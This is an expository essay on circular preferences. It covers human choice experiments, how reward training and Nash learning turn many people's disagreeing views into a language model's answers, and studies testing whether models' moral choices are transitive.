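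Birnbaum has another objection to using totals for one person. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes the method of Regenwetter and colleagues as assuming that a person draws a ranking at random for every choice. Real choices are often linked. If Jim had asked his adviser about all three pairs every time they met, she would never have given a circular set of answers, because her ranking changed only from day to day. Her totals would have been the same, so grouping answers by occasion can settle questions that the totals leave open.

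Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, requires researchers to ask every question at least twice. Three questions have eight possible sets of answers, and the model assumes that each person's true preferences match one of these sets, which may be circular. Each question has its own error rate, which researchers estimate from how often people answer it differently when asked again. If all the error rates are 10%, a person who ranks A above B and B above C will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about 8% of the time, but will do so both times less than 1% of the time. Someone whose true preferences are circular in this way will give those answers both times 53% of the time.

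Birnbaum applied the model to an experiment by Butler and Pogrebna, in which 100 people twice answered questions about 11 sets of three gambles. In one set, gamble X had equal chances of paying £15, £15 or £3, gamble Y always paid £10, and gamble Z had equal chances of paying £27, £5 or £5. Of the 100 people, 26 chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z both times. Birnbaum estimated that 51% truly had these preferences. The estimates for two other sets were 34% and 38%, and the average over all 11 sets was 18%. The theory that Butler and Pogrebna were testing predicted the opposite circle, which nobody chose both times in any of these three sets.

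The estimate of 51% is shaky, because the true-and-error model fits the answers to that set poorly. It also assumes that people's true preferences stayed the same between the two rounds, although the participants had to rank the gambles in between. But at least some of these people probably did have circular preferences, because the 26 repeated circles are hard to explain otherwise. A hundred people like Jim's adviser, drawing a new ranking for every question, would produce about nine. Mistakes could produce 25 on average, but only if all 100 people had the same ranking, guessed on one particular pair, and made no mistakes on the other two.

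### A dispute about job candidates

In 2016, researchers disagreed in print about whether circular choices in another experiment were real or an aggregation artifact. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, asked 21 people to choose between job candidates. Participants saw three pairs of bars, one after another, and the heights of each pair showed how the two candidates compared on one quality. For the crucial choices, the candidates had the same three heights in a different order:

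| | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | Middle |
| B | Middle | High | Low |
| C | Low | Middle | High |

All three candidates have the same average, but A beats B on two qualities, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Tsetsos and colleagues proposed that people give less weight to whichever bar is lower in each pair, which favours the candidate who wins more often. This would produce the same kind of circle as the choices among May's marriage partners. They argued that this habit is useful because, in their simulations, it made choices more accurate when the brain adds random noise as it combines the information.

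Eleven of the 21 participants significantly violated the weak utility model, but only three violated the triangle inequality. Tsetsos and colleagues thought the triangle inequality was too lenient here. If someone has a circular preference and makes mistakes at the same rate e on each pair, the three probabilities around the circle add up to 3(1 − e). The triangle inequality allows a sum of up to 2, so this person will pass if e is at least one third.

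Davis-Stober and colleagues replied that the result might come from combining different types of trial, and that people who valued each candidate independently of the rival could have produced it. The order of the qualities changed from trial to trial, so a participant who judged only by the last pair of bars would rank the candidates ABC when quality 1 came last, BCA when quality 2 came last, and CAB when quality 3 came last. This participant's ranking would depend on the last quality just as the ranking of Jim's adviser depended on the building.

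In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) rejected the criticism, called the analysis misleading and presented further evidence for their original findings. No mixture of rankings explains the choices of the three participants who violated the triangle inequality, unless their results were due to chance. The totals for at least eight of the other participants could come from either a circular preference plus mistakes or rankings that changed between trials.

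## How a model trained on many people's text could turn their disagreement into answers

A language model learns from people who disagree, but it usually gives a single answer when asked whether patient A or patient B should get the treatment. The disagreement could turn into that answer in at least four simple ways. The model could always give the most common view. It could draw a view at random for each question, with probability proportional to the number of people who hold it. It could keep to one person's outlook for a whole conversation. Or, if training on many people's comparisons has given every answer a score, it could pick the answer with the higher score.

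All four routes are idealisations. Developers train a model in several stages, and it may follow different routes on different questions, or none of them exactly. We assume for now that every person has a consistent ranking and that the model has learned their views perfectly. Any circular preference then comes from how the model combines those views.

Most of the learning happens in pre-training, when the model is trained to predict the next token in a text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a share p of the texts that compare A with B favour A, and the model gives A a probability of q. The average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. So if two thirds of the texts favour A, a model that minimises this penalty gives A a probability of two thirds.

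### Giving the most common answer

If the software always picks the most likely token, the model gives the majority's answer on every pair. In the hospital group, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

Such a model has exactly the same cycle rate as the population's majority preferences. McGarvey's theorem shows that these preferences can contain anywhere from zero circular triples to the largest possible number. If the majority preferences fit a ranking, the model's answers fit it too, no matter how many people disagree with it.

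### Drawing each answer separately

Suppose the model picks each answer independently, with probability equal to the share of people who give it. For the hospital group, its answers to the three questions will form a circle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three, just as when Jim combined his adviser's answers from unrelated days.

A model can give circular answers even when the majority's preferences are transitive. If 70% of a group rank three patients ABC and the other 30% rank them CBA, then 70% agree with the ranking ABC on each pair, so the majority preferences are transitive. The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. It will choose the opposite circle with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Its answers will therefore be circular in 21% of runs, although no person in the group has circular preferences. This happens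 because the model takes some answers from people with one ranking and some from people with the reverse.

The hospital group's one-in-three chance of a circle is the highest possible when answers are drawn separately from a population of people with consistent preferences. Let p, q and r be the shares who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and let S be their sum. The chance of a circle is pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r), which equals 1 − S + (pq + qr + rp). For a given S, pq + qr + rp is largest when the three shares are equal, which makes it S²/3. In such a population S lies between 1 and 2, and 1 − S + S²/3 reaches its maximum of 1/3 at both ends of that range.

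If a researcher asks each question many times, the model's answers will split in the same proportions as the population's. Its most frequent answer to each question will therefore match the majority's. These answers form a circle for the hospital group and fit the ranking ABC for the 70/30 group.

### Keeping one outlook for a whole conversation

Three answers in a row normally come from one person, and a model may imitate this. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot in the same role never picks one, but it generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, so at each point a set of possible objects remains.

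The same process never produces a circle in the hospital example. Asked to choose between A and B, the model picks A with probability two thirds. Only the rankings ABC and CAB fit that answer, so the model is equally likely to pick B or C when it compares them next. If it picks B, only ABC is left and it must choose A over C, but if it picks C, only CAB is left and it must choose C over A. If the model instead picks B over A at the start, only BCA fits, so it must choose B over C and C over A.

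Over many conversations, the model still chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Separate draws give the same totals, so the two routes can be distinguished only by how answers in the same conversation relate to each other.

The model avoids circles in this way only if it can see its earlier answers. If a researcher opens a new conversation for each pair, the model may start each one with a different outlook, and the chance of a circle rises back to one in three. A model could therefore be perfectly consistent in its conversation with every user and still produce circles more often than coin flips would in a test that asks each question in a new conversation.

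In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a view of chatbots in which something like this could happen. They think that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. In their formal statement of the view, later training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants rather than a single one, and the text of each conversation narrows that distribution further. Each persona's traits tend to go together. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds could go on to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying that there are 38 US states.

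If later training narrows the distribution of personas until nearly every conversation has the same Assistant, the model will resemble one person whose preferences stay much the same from day to day. Those preferences could still be inconsistent: a persona that chose like the 17 students May found to have circular preferences would produce a circle in every conversation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings predict models' preferences better than one does, which is compatible with a choice among outlooks.

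### Ranking the answers by a single score

After pre-training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score. They then train the language model to produce replies with high scores.

The usual way to turn scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted share of people who prefer A is

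P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of log 2, or about 0.69, predicts that two thirds will prefer A.

No set of scores can fit the hospital group. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a case with the same three majorities of two thirds. A's score would have to exceed B's by log 2, B's exceed C's by log 2, and C's exceed A's by log 2. These differences would add up to 3 log 2, but they must add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once.

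Training still produces scores that fit the comparisons as closely as possible. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank the options in the same order as Borda scores do. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options is compared equally often, and a reward model that has no information about which annotator made each comparison.

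If the scores predict fewer wins for A than it actually gets, raising r(A) improves the fit, and if they predict too many, lowering r(A) does. At the best fit, each option's predicted average share of wins therefore equals its real share. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also showed this. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted share, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by their real shares, which are the Borda scores.

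Suppose 40% of a population rank the patients ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so the majority preferences are circular. Adding up each patient's shares of wins against the other two gives

- A: 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05
- B: 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10
- C: 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85

Halving these sums gives the Borda scores, in the same order. The reward model therefore ranks the patients B, A, C. A language model that always follows this ranking never gives circular answers, but it picks B over A, although 65% of people prefer A, and A over C, although 60% prefer C. The ranking A, B, C would have gone against only one majority, the 60% who prefer C to A.

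The fitted scores can also be turned back into predicted shares:

| | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit's prediction is about 17 points too low at every step of the circle, so the largest majority stays above half and the other two fall below it.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the order can also depend on which comparisons the annotators happened to make. If nobody compared C with A, the scores would fit the other two majorities perfectly and the ranking would be ABC. Leaving out the comparison of A with B instead gives BCA, and leaving out B with C gives CAB, so any of the three patients can come first even though the population is the same.

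Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved a result about scores that does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. They count a reward as capturing a population's preferences if, in every pair of replies, the one a majority prefers has the higher score. If there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. This is because, as with a single respondent, scores can reproduce a full set of answers if and only if the answers are transitive.

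It is less clear how often this matters. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three replies produce a cycle. They also prove that, for a fixed number of annotators, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows, even if some replies are more popular than others. But one cycle among thousands of possible replies may not affect the few that a moral question is about.

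When there is no cycle, the theorem guarantees only that suitable scores exist. Ordinary training may not find them, because it follows the Borda scores. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small language model and simulated people who compared colours. Three fifths of the people ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the rest ranked red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats both other colours by majority, but red has the highest Borda score, and after reward training the model almost always answered red. When the researchers removed green from the comparisons, the model almost always answered blue.

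In another of their experiments, the simulated people had the three hospital rankings, with colours in place of patients. These rankings give equal Borda scores, but the model ended up always answering green, presumably because green had gained a tiny lead by chance. Most developers limit this effect by penalising the language model for moving too far from its pre-trained state. A model trained with that penalty may still vary its replies. If it draws a reply separately for each pair, its choices in a single run can be circular even though the scores are not.

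A single score also hides how much the annotators disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores, and tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies that annotators had judged either by helpfulness or by harmlessness. In one version, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone, and 53% with the two combined. An ordinary reward model would not reveal this conflict between the two standards, although revealing it does not settle which reply should be preferred.

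### Scores for patients and scores for replies

This theory does not directly predict the results of a test of moral choices, because a reward model scores a reply to a particular prompt. The calculation with 40%, 35% and 25% fits a prompt such as "Which of the three patients should get the treatment?", where A, B and C are competing replies. In a test of transitivity, "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are three separate prompts. The reward model scores "A" separately as a reply to "A or B?" and as a reply to "C or A?", and the theorem by Liu and colleagues does not relate the two scores.

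If annotators compared the two possible replies to each of these questions, the reward model could score A higher in the first question, B in the second and C in the third. Each score would accurately reflect what most people want, and a language model that always picked the higher-scoring reply would reproduce the majority cycle. So reward training prevents circles only if the model uses the same score for each patient in every question. A model would plausibly do this to some extent, since it has to handle many questions that nobody in the training data asked, but the mathematics does not require it.

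A reward model may also be too coarse to distinguish some options. Dong and colleagues show that a model that can't tell A from C gives both the same score and misses part of what people prefer. A more detailed model can tell them apart, but it then has to handle the circular preference. In their experiments on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

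### Training without a single score

Some training methods don't assign each reply a single score. Munos and colleagues proposed one called Nash learning from human feedback, in which a preference model takes two replies as input and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Its predictions don't have to fit a ranking, so it can represent a majority cycle exactly.

The language model then plays a game against a rival. Each gives a reply, and a reply wins with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, here a way of choosing replies that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the hospital group, the solution is to name each patient a third of the time. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a method from the same family on their simulated people, the model named each colour about 33% of the time.

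In the population with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the solution is to answer A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Against this mixture, every patient wins half the time. For example, A wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.5, where the first term counts A's tie with itself as half a win. B, which has the highest reward score, now appears least often.

These proportions also differ from people's first choices, since 35% of the population put B first. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that games of this general kind, with smoothly varying payoffs, can't match a population's preferences exactly. A method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) is designed for proportionality instead, but at any finite setting of its main parameter, it can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences fit a ranking.

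Nash learning sometimes produces a model that always gives the same reply to a question. Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, this happens exactly when one reply beats every other by majority. In one of their examples, three replies form a majority cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the model always gives the fourth and never shows the cycle. When a question has only two possible replies, the model always gives the one the majority prefers. A model that learned "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" separately by this method would therefore reproduce a majority cycle in full, as a reward-trained model could.

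Researchers have tested these methods on language models as well as on invented populations. Munos and colleagues applied theirs to summarising text, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) develops a later version for post-training. Nash learning doesn't necessarily make a model's moral answers circular, and reward training doesn't guarantee that they won't be.

### When different people write about different pairs

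So far, the same population has supplied the views on every pair. On the web, people choose what to write about, so those who discuss one moral choice may differ from those who discuss another.

Suppose patient A is the youngest, B is the sickest, and C has waited longest. Children's doctors write most of the text comparing A with B, and 90% of them put A first. Emergency doctors write most of the text comparing B with C, and 90% of them put B first. Hospital managers write most of the text comparing A with C, and they are evenly split. Suppose also that each person's ranking is consistent and that the model learns all three proportions perfectly.

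The triangle inequality fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, which is above the limit of 1. If each answer is drawn separately, the model's answers form a circle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41. This is higher than the maximum of one in three that any single consistent population could produce.

In a more extreme case, all the children's doctors and emergency doctors rank the patients ABC, and all the managers rank them CBA. The managers write only about A and C, and the doctors write only about the other two pairs. The texts then unanimously favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the model will give circular answers every time. Yet no individual has circular preferences. The majority doesn't either if the three groups are equally large and everyone votes on every pair, since two thirds of the voters rank the patients ABC.

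In both cases the language model's choices violate the random utility model. This does not show that any of the people who wrote the training text had circular preferences, or that the language model learned badly.

Economists face the same difficulty when they test whether shoppers with varied but consistent tastes could have made the purchases observed at different prices. The basic test in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) assumes that the distribution of tastes is the same at every price. The corresponding assumption for a language model is that the mix of rankings is the same among the people who wrote about each pair of options, but nobody selected those people to make this true.

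Feedback data are easier to control than web text, because a developer can assign comparisons to annotators at random, so that the groups who judge different pairs differ only by chance. But it is often hard to check afterwards whether the groups differed only by chance. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the judgments of different groups of annotators, could not use PRISM, a well-known collection of chatbot feedback, because each conversation has one participant and no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, another collection, has combined scores with no record of who gave them. Without several judgments per person, a researcher can't tell whether the annotators' own preferences were transitive.

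If separate groups of writers each discuss only one of the pairs, the text contains no direct evidence of which views go together. This is a problem even for a model that keeps to one outlook in each conversation, because it needs to have learned which views belong to that outlook. The reasons people give may provide some indirect evidence. Someone who puts A before B because the young have the most life ahead of them would probably put A before C as well, and a model that has learned to connect views with reasons could infer this.

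## Whether models answer like one person, an average or a varied population

How a model combines people's views affects how much its answers vary. If people split evenly over whether a doctor should break a promise to a patient, a model that draws each reply separately from the range of their views will also split about evenly over a hundred replies. A model that always gives the most common view, or the reply with the highest score, will hardly vary. Comparing a model's repeated replies with many people's answers can therefore help show how it combines their views.

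Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models usually come close to a group's average rating or majority verdict. But their answers vary much less than people's, and models are poor at predicting what a particular person will answer.

### Matching the central answer

Models' moral ratings follow human averages closely. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The correlation between a model's ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlations were still 0.89 to 0.95 on the half of the scenarios that were newly written, which are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

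A high correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's shows only that the two tend to rise and fall together. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings of two older models correlated highly with the averages of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This may be partly because an average over many people can take finer values than a single rating. Still, a model's ratings can't rank two situations that it scores the same.

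In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the moral verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators 88–89% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so we can't tell from this score whether a model follows the majority or answers like one more annotator.

A model can also judge someone's character as people do but attribute different motives to them. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a physician who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. On a six-point scale, people rated the physician's moral character 1.23 points higher for reporting the fraud, but rated the physician's wish to help others no higher. All five models also rated the physician's character higher for reporting, but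 they rated the wish to help others higher too, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

Models' estimates of the average view on everyday social norms are more accurate than almost any individual's own ratings. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans, who each rated the appropriateness of 50 out of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people's own ratings did. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer to the average than at least 98% of the people.

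However, the researchers told the models to estimate the average rating, whereas they asked people for their own. Someone who thinks reading in church is perfectly appropriate has not made a mistake if others disagree. Strimling and colleagues argue that people giving such ratings are largely reporting what society accepts, which would make the comparison fairer, but they also suggest a future study in which both people and models predict the average.

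*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compared people and models using 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Both answered whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. Their score combined how often they sided with the majority and how often they predicted it correctly. Of 35 models, 25 scored below the median of 2,046 people, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of them. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have scored higher than nearly everyone, so training on many people's text does not guarantee that a model will answer like the majority. However, many of the models are now old, and the statements were about common sense, not morality.

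### Asking the same model again and again

Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, they counted this as 90% of an imaginary group agreeing. They then scored each statement by how close the group came to unanimity and how well its members predicted the majority view. These scores correlated with those from real people at 0.43 at most, while scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, which made their imaginary groups almost unanimous.

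Repeated replies show the same lack of variety. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used 2,262 dilemmas in which someone seeks advice and has two possible courses of action. Ten people chose between the actions in each dilemma, and 25 models each replied 20 times. When people were about evenly split, an average of more than 91% of a model's replies recommended the same action. If a model had drawn each reply from an evenly split population, the figure would have been about 59%. (It would be above 50% because 20 draws rarely split exactly in half.)

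Switching between models restores little of the variety. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%, whereas ten random draws from an evenly split population would give about 62%. With only ten people per dilemma, some of the even splits probably came from questions on which the wider public leans one way, but this would explain only a small part of the gap. The models didn't always follow the majority either, and some leading models favoured the opposite action in 15–20% of the dilemmas where at least eight of the ten people agreed.

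These dilemmas test traits such as empathy and assertiveness, so they are not strictly moral. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but less extreme pattern on moral questions. Its dilemmas came from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and each had about 32 human verdicts. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts as people had given. When nearly everyone agreed, the models' proportions were close to people's. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from people's by about 34 percentage points, for example 84 to 16 instead of 50 to 50. Combining different models' replies reduced the gap only to about 30 points.

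The models' reasons were less varied too. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, while people's ten most common made up 35% of theirs.

The most extreme case comes from a single model and a question about language. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 rated a person's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". People's ratings for "only" averaged 4.31 out of 5, but all 2,400 of the model's replies were 5. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, but the replies barely changed because one token had nearly all the probability. They take this as evidence that sampling a model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people.

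Post-training probably causes some of the loss. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, and tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people who gave each answer. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people agree and worsened them on questions where people disagree. We would expect this if pre-training teaches a model the proportions and later training favours a single reply. The best model scored 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally popular.

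Models may still have more information about human disagreement than is apparent from their replies. Dillion and colleagues had four models rate each moral scenario 500 times, and this was consistently among the worst ways to reproduce the spread of human ratings. Asking a model directly how much people's ratings would vary usually worked better. So a model might correctly estimate that people are evenly split and still give the same verdict every time. Tests of transitivity use the model's own verdicts, so they depend on the narrower range of its replies.

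### Simulating particular people

Researchers also try to restore variety by describing a person to the model and asking how that person would answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) did this with the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. Some questions are about morality, but others are about matters such as trust and corruption. Their benchmark was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and education.

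On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and none of the four models did better. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% correctly, and the models predicted 17–25% when they gave a single answer. The models were much better at predicting groups. Their estimates of the share of people giving each answer on the American survey differed from the real shares by only 0.01–0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

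The simulated people were often caricatures. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Other simulations make groups too similar. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) compared models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. People gave higher ratings to headlines that suited their own side than to those that suited the other. Compared with the human gap, the gap was 86% as large in GPT-5.2's simulated ratings, 36% as large in those of Gemma, a smaller model, and absent in those of a small version of Llama.

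People simulated by language models tend to give something close to the average human answer to each question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split each real person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. On 133 survey questions, the average simulated answers correlated at 0.77 with the average human answers. But across four datasets, none of them about moral judgment, the simulations explained only 1.8–10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the simulations. In three of the datasets, the simulated answers also varied less than the human answers, with a typical spread 49–63% as large.

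This is not mainly because people's answers are unstable. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of that stable variation came from views on particular questions rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. The simulations recovered about a tenth of these stable, question-specific views, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

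A model's answers can also become more varied without better matching those of individual people. After further training on human answers, the spread of one model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less of people's question-specific views than before. Dillion and colleagues found a similarly weak match on moral questions about family life. They gave a model the characteristics of 16,000 real people from 32 countries, and its answers correlated at only 0.28 with those people's answers.

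### Consequences for cycles

None of these studies tests for cycles. Unlike Wasson and colleagues, the researchers did not ask for a choice on every pair from a set of options. Even a perfect match on each question separately would not show how often individuals' preferences are circular, because that depends on how each person's answers combine across questions.

The hospital group's majorities would be the same if two people chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the third made the opposite choice each time. But the average cycle rate would then be 100% instead of 0%.

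A lack of variety also affects how often a model's answers are circular. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer 91% of the time on each pair, independently of the other pairs. For the hospital group, its answers will form a circle with probability 0.91³ + 0.09³, or about 75%, compared with 33% if it drew each answer at random from the three people. For the group in which 70% have the ranking ABC and 30% have CBA, the chance of a circle falls from 21% to about 8%. In both cases, less variety moves the model's rate of circular answers towards the majority's, which is 100% in the hospital group and 0% in the other.

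It can also make a model violate the random utility model even when the population satisfies it. Around the hospital circle, the model's three choice probabilities add up to 273%, although all three people are consistent and no mixture of rankings can exceed 200%.

These calculations assume that the model's usual answer is the majority's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, leading models departed from the majority verdict about 12% of the time. Suppose a model departed from a population's transitive majority preferences on 12% of pairs. If the departures were independent of one another, about 11% of triples would be circular (0.12 × 0.88). If the model was instead consistently following a slightly different ranking, no triples would be circular. A model could therefore agree with the majority on 88% of pairs and still have circular preferences where the majority has none.

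## What tests of transitivity in language models have found

Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested five models for cycles in moral choices, using a design based on an earlier experiment on people. The options come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by a small number of distinct concerns. The seven used in the study are authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity.

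Each option is a one-sentence situation that violates one principle. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about how stupid Americans are (loyalty), and a man blocks his wife from leaving home (liberty). The model had to choose the morally worse situation in each of the 21 pairs.

Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of situations, ranging from the most severe violations to the mildest, and showed every pair in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets across the five models. The labels "1" and "2" together received more than 98% of the first-token probability in every model, so refusals and other replies hardly mattered.

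### Mostly one ranking, with a few circles

They checked each set against the weak utility model, the random utility model, and a stricter version of the weak utility model. The strict version requires the language model to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair with probability at least 0.9.

| | Weak utility model | Strict 90% version | Random utility model | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
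| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 420 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 of 420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 420 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 14 of 420 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

The last column adds up the circular triples that Wasson and colleagues list for the sets that failed the weak utility model. Each set has 35 triples, so 12 sets have 420.

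A fit in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 two-way questions, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) fit a ranking. Five models answering at random would probably not have produced any fits in 60 sets.

The failures were also mostly small. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had only one circular triple. The cycle rate over all 60 sets was 1.9%, compared with about 25% for choices made by coin toss, and it ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5.2 to 3.3% for Llama 4. The test of the weak utility model is all-or-nothing, so a set with one circular triple out of 35 fails just as a set with ten does.

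These cycle rates use each model's more likely answer on every pair. A user who gets one sampled reply per question could see more cycles, because most of the rankings were not firm. DeepSeek's answers fit the weak utility model in nine sets and the strict version in none, so every set had at least one pair on which it would depart from its ranking more than one time in ten.

The choices fitted the random utility model much less often than the weak utility model, and Wasson and colleagues see little evidence that the models draw their moral choices from several rankings. A set of choices can fail the random utility model even when the answers are very decisive. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with a probability of 0.99 each, and A over C with a probability of 0.92. These choices pass the strict 90% test with the ranking ABC, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.92 is 1.06, which exceeds the triangle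 inequality's limit of 1. Llama 4's only set that passed the 90% test failed the random utility model, so it must have had some similar imbalance.

The count of 13 is also hard to compare with results for people. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested individuals, they counted only violations too large to be explained by chance. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, without sampling error, so they counted any violation larger than a rounding error. If the 0.92 in the example were 0.97, the sum would be 1.01 and the set would still fail, although nobody could detect such a small excess by asking a person each question 20 times. Some of the 47 failures could be this slight. Others must be more serious, since 24 of the sets didn't fit any single ranking either.

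### Swapping the two situations

A language model that judges only the situations should give the same verdict whichever one comes first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and block, swapping the order changed the ranking or the list of circular triples. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the choices fitted the weak utility model, and in five, whether they fitted the random utility model.

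The figure of 26 combines trivial changes with enormous ones. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks, and in the other three the two rankings disagree on only one or two of the 21 pairs. Grok's two rankings for the most severe block disagree on 20 of the 21:

- **Original order:** liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty
- **Swapped order:** loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty

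In the original order, Grok judged the man who blocks his wife from leaving home the worst of the seven and the ambassador's joke the least bad. After the swap, it judged the joke the worst and the man the least bad. Llama 4 and Gemini each likewise reversed 20 of the 21 choices in one block.

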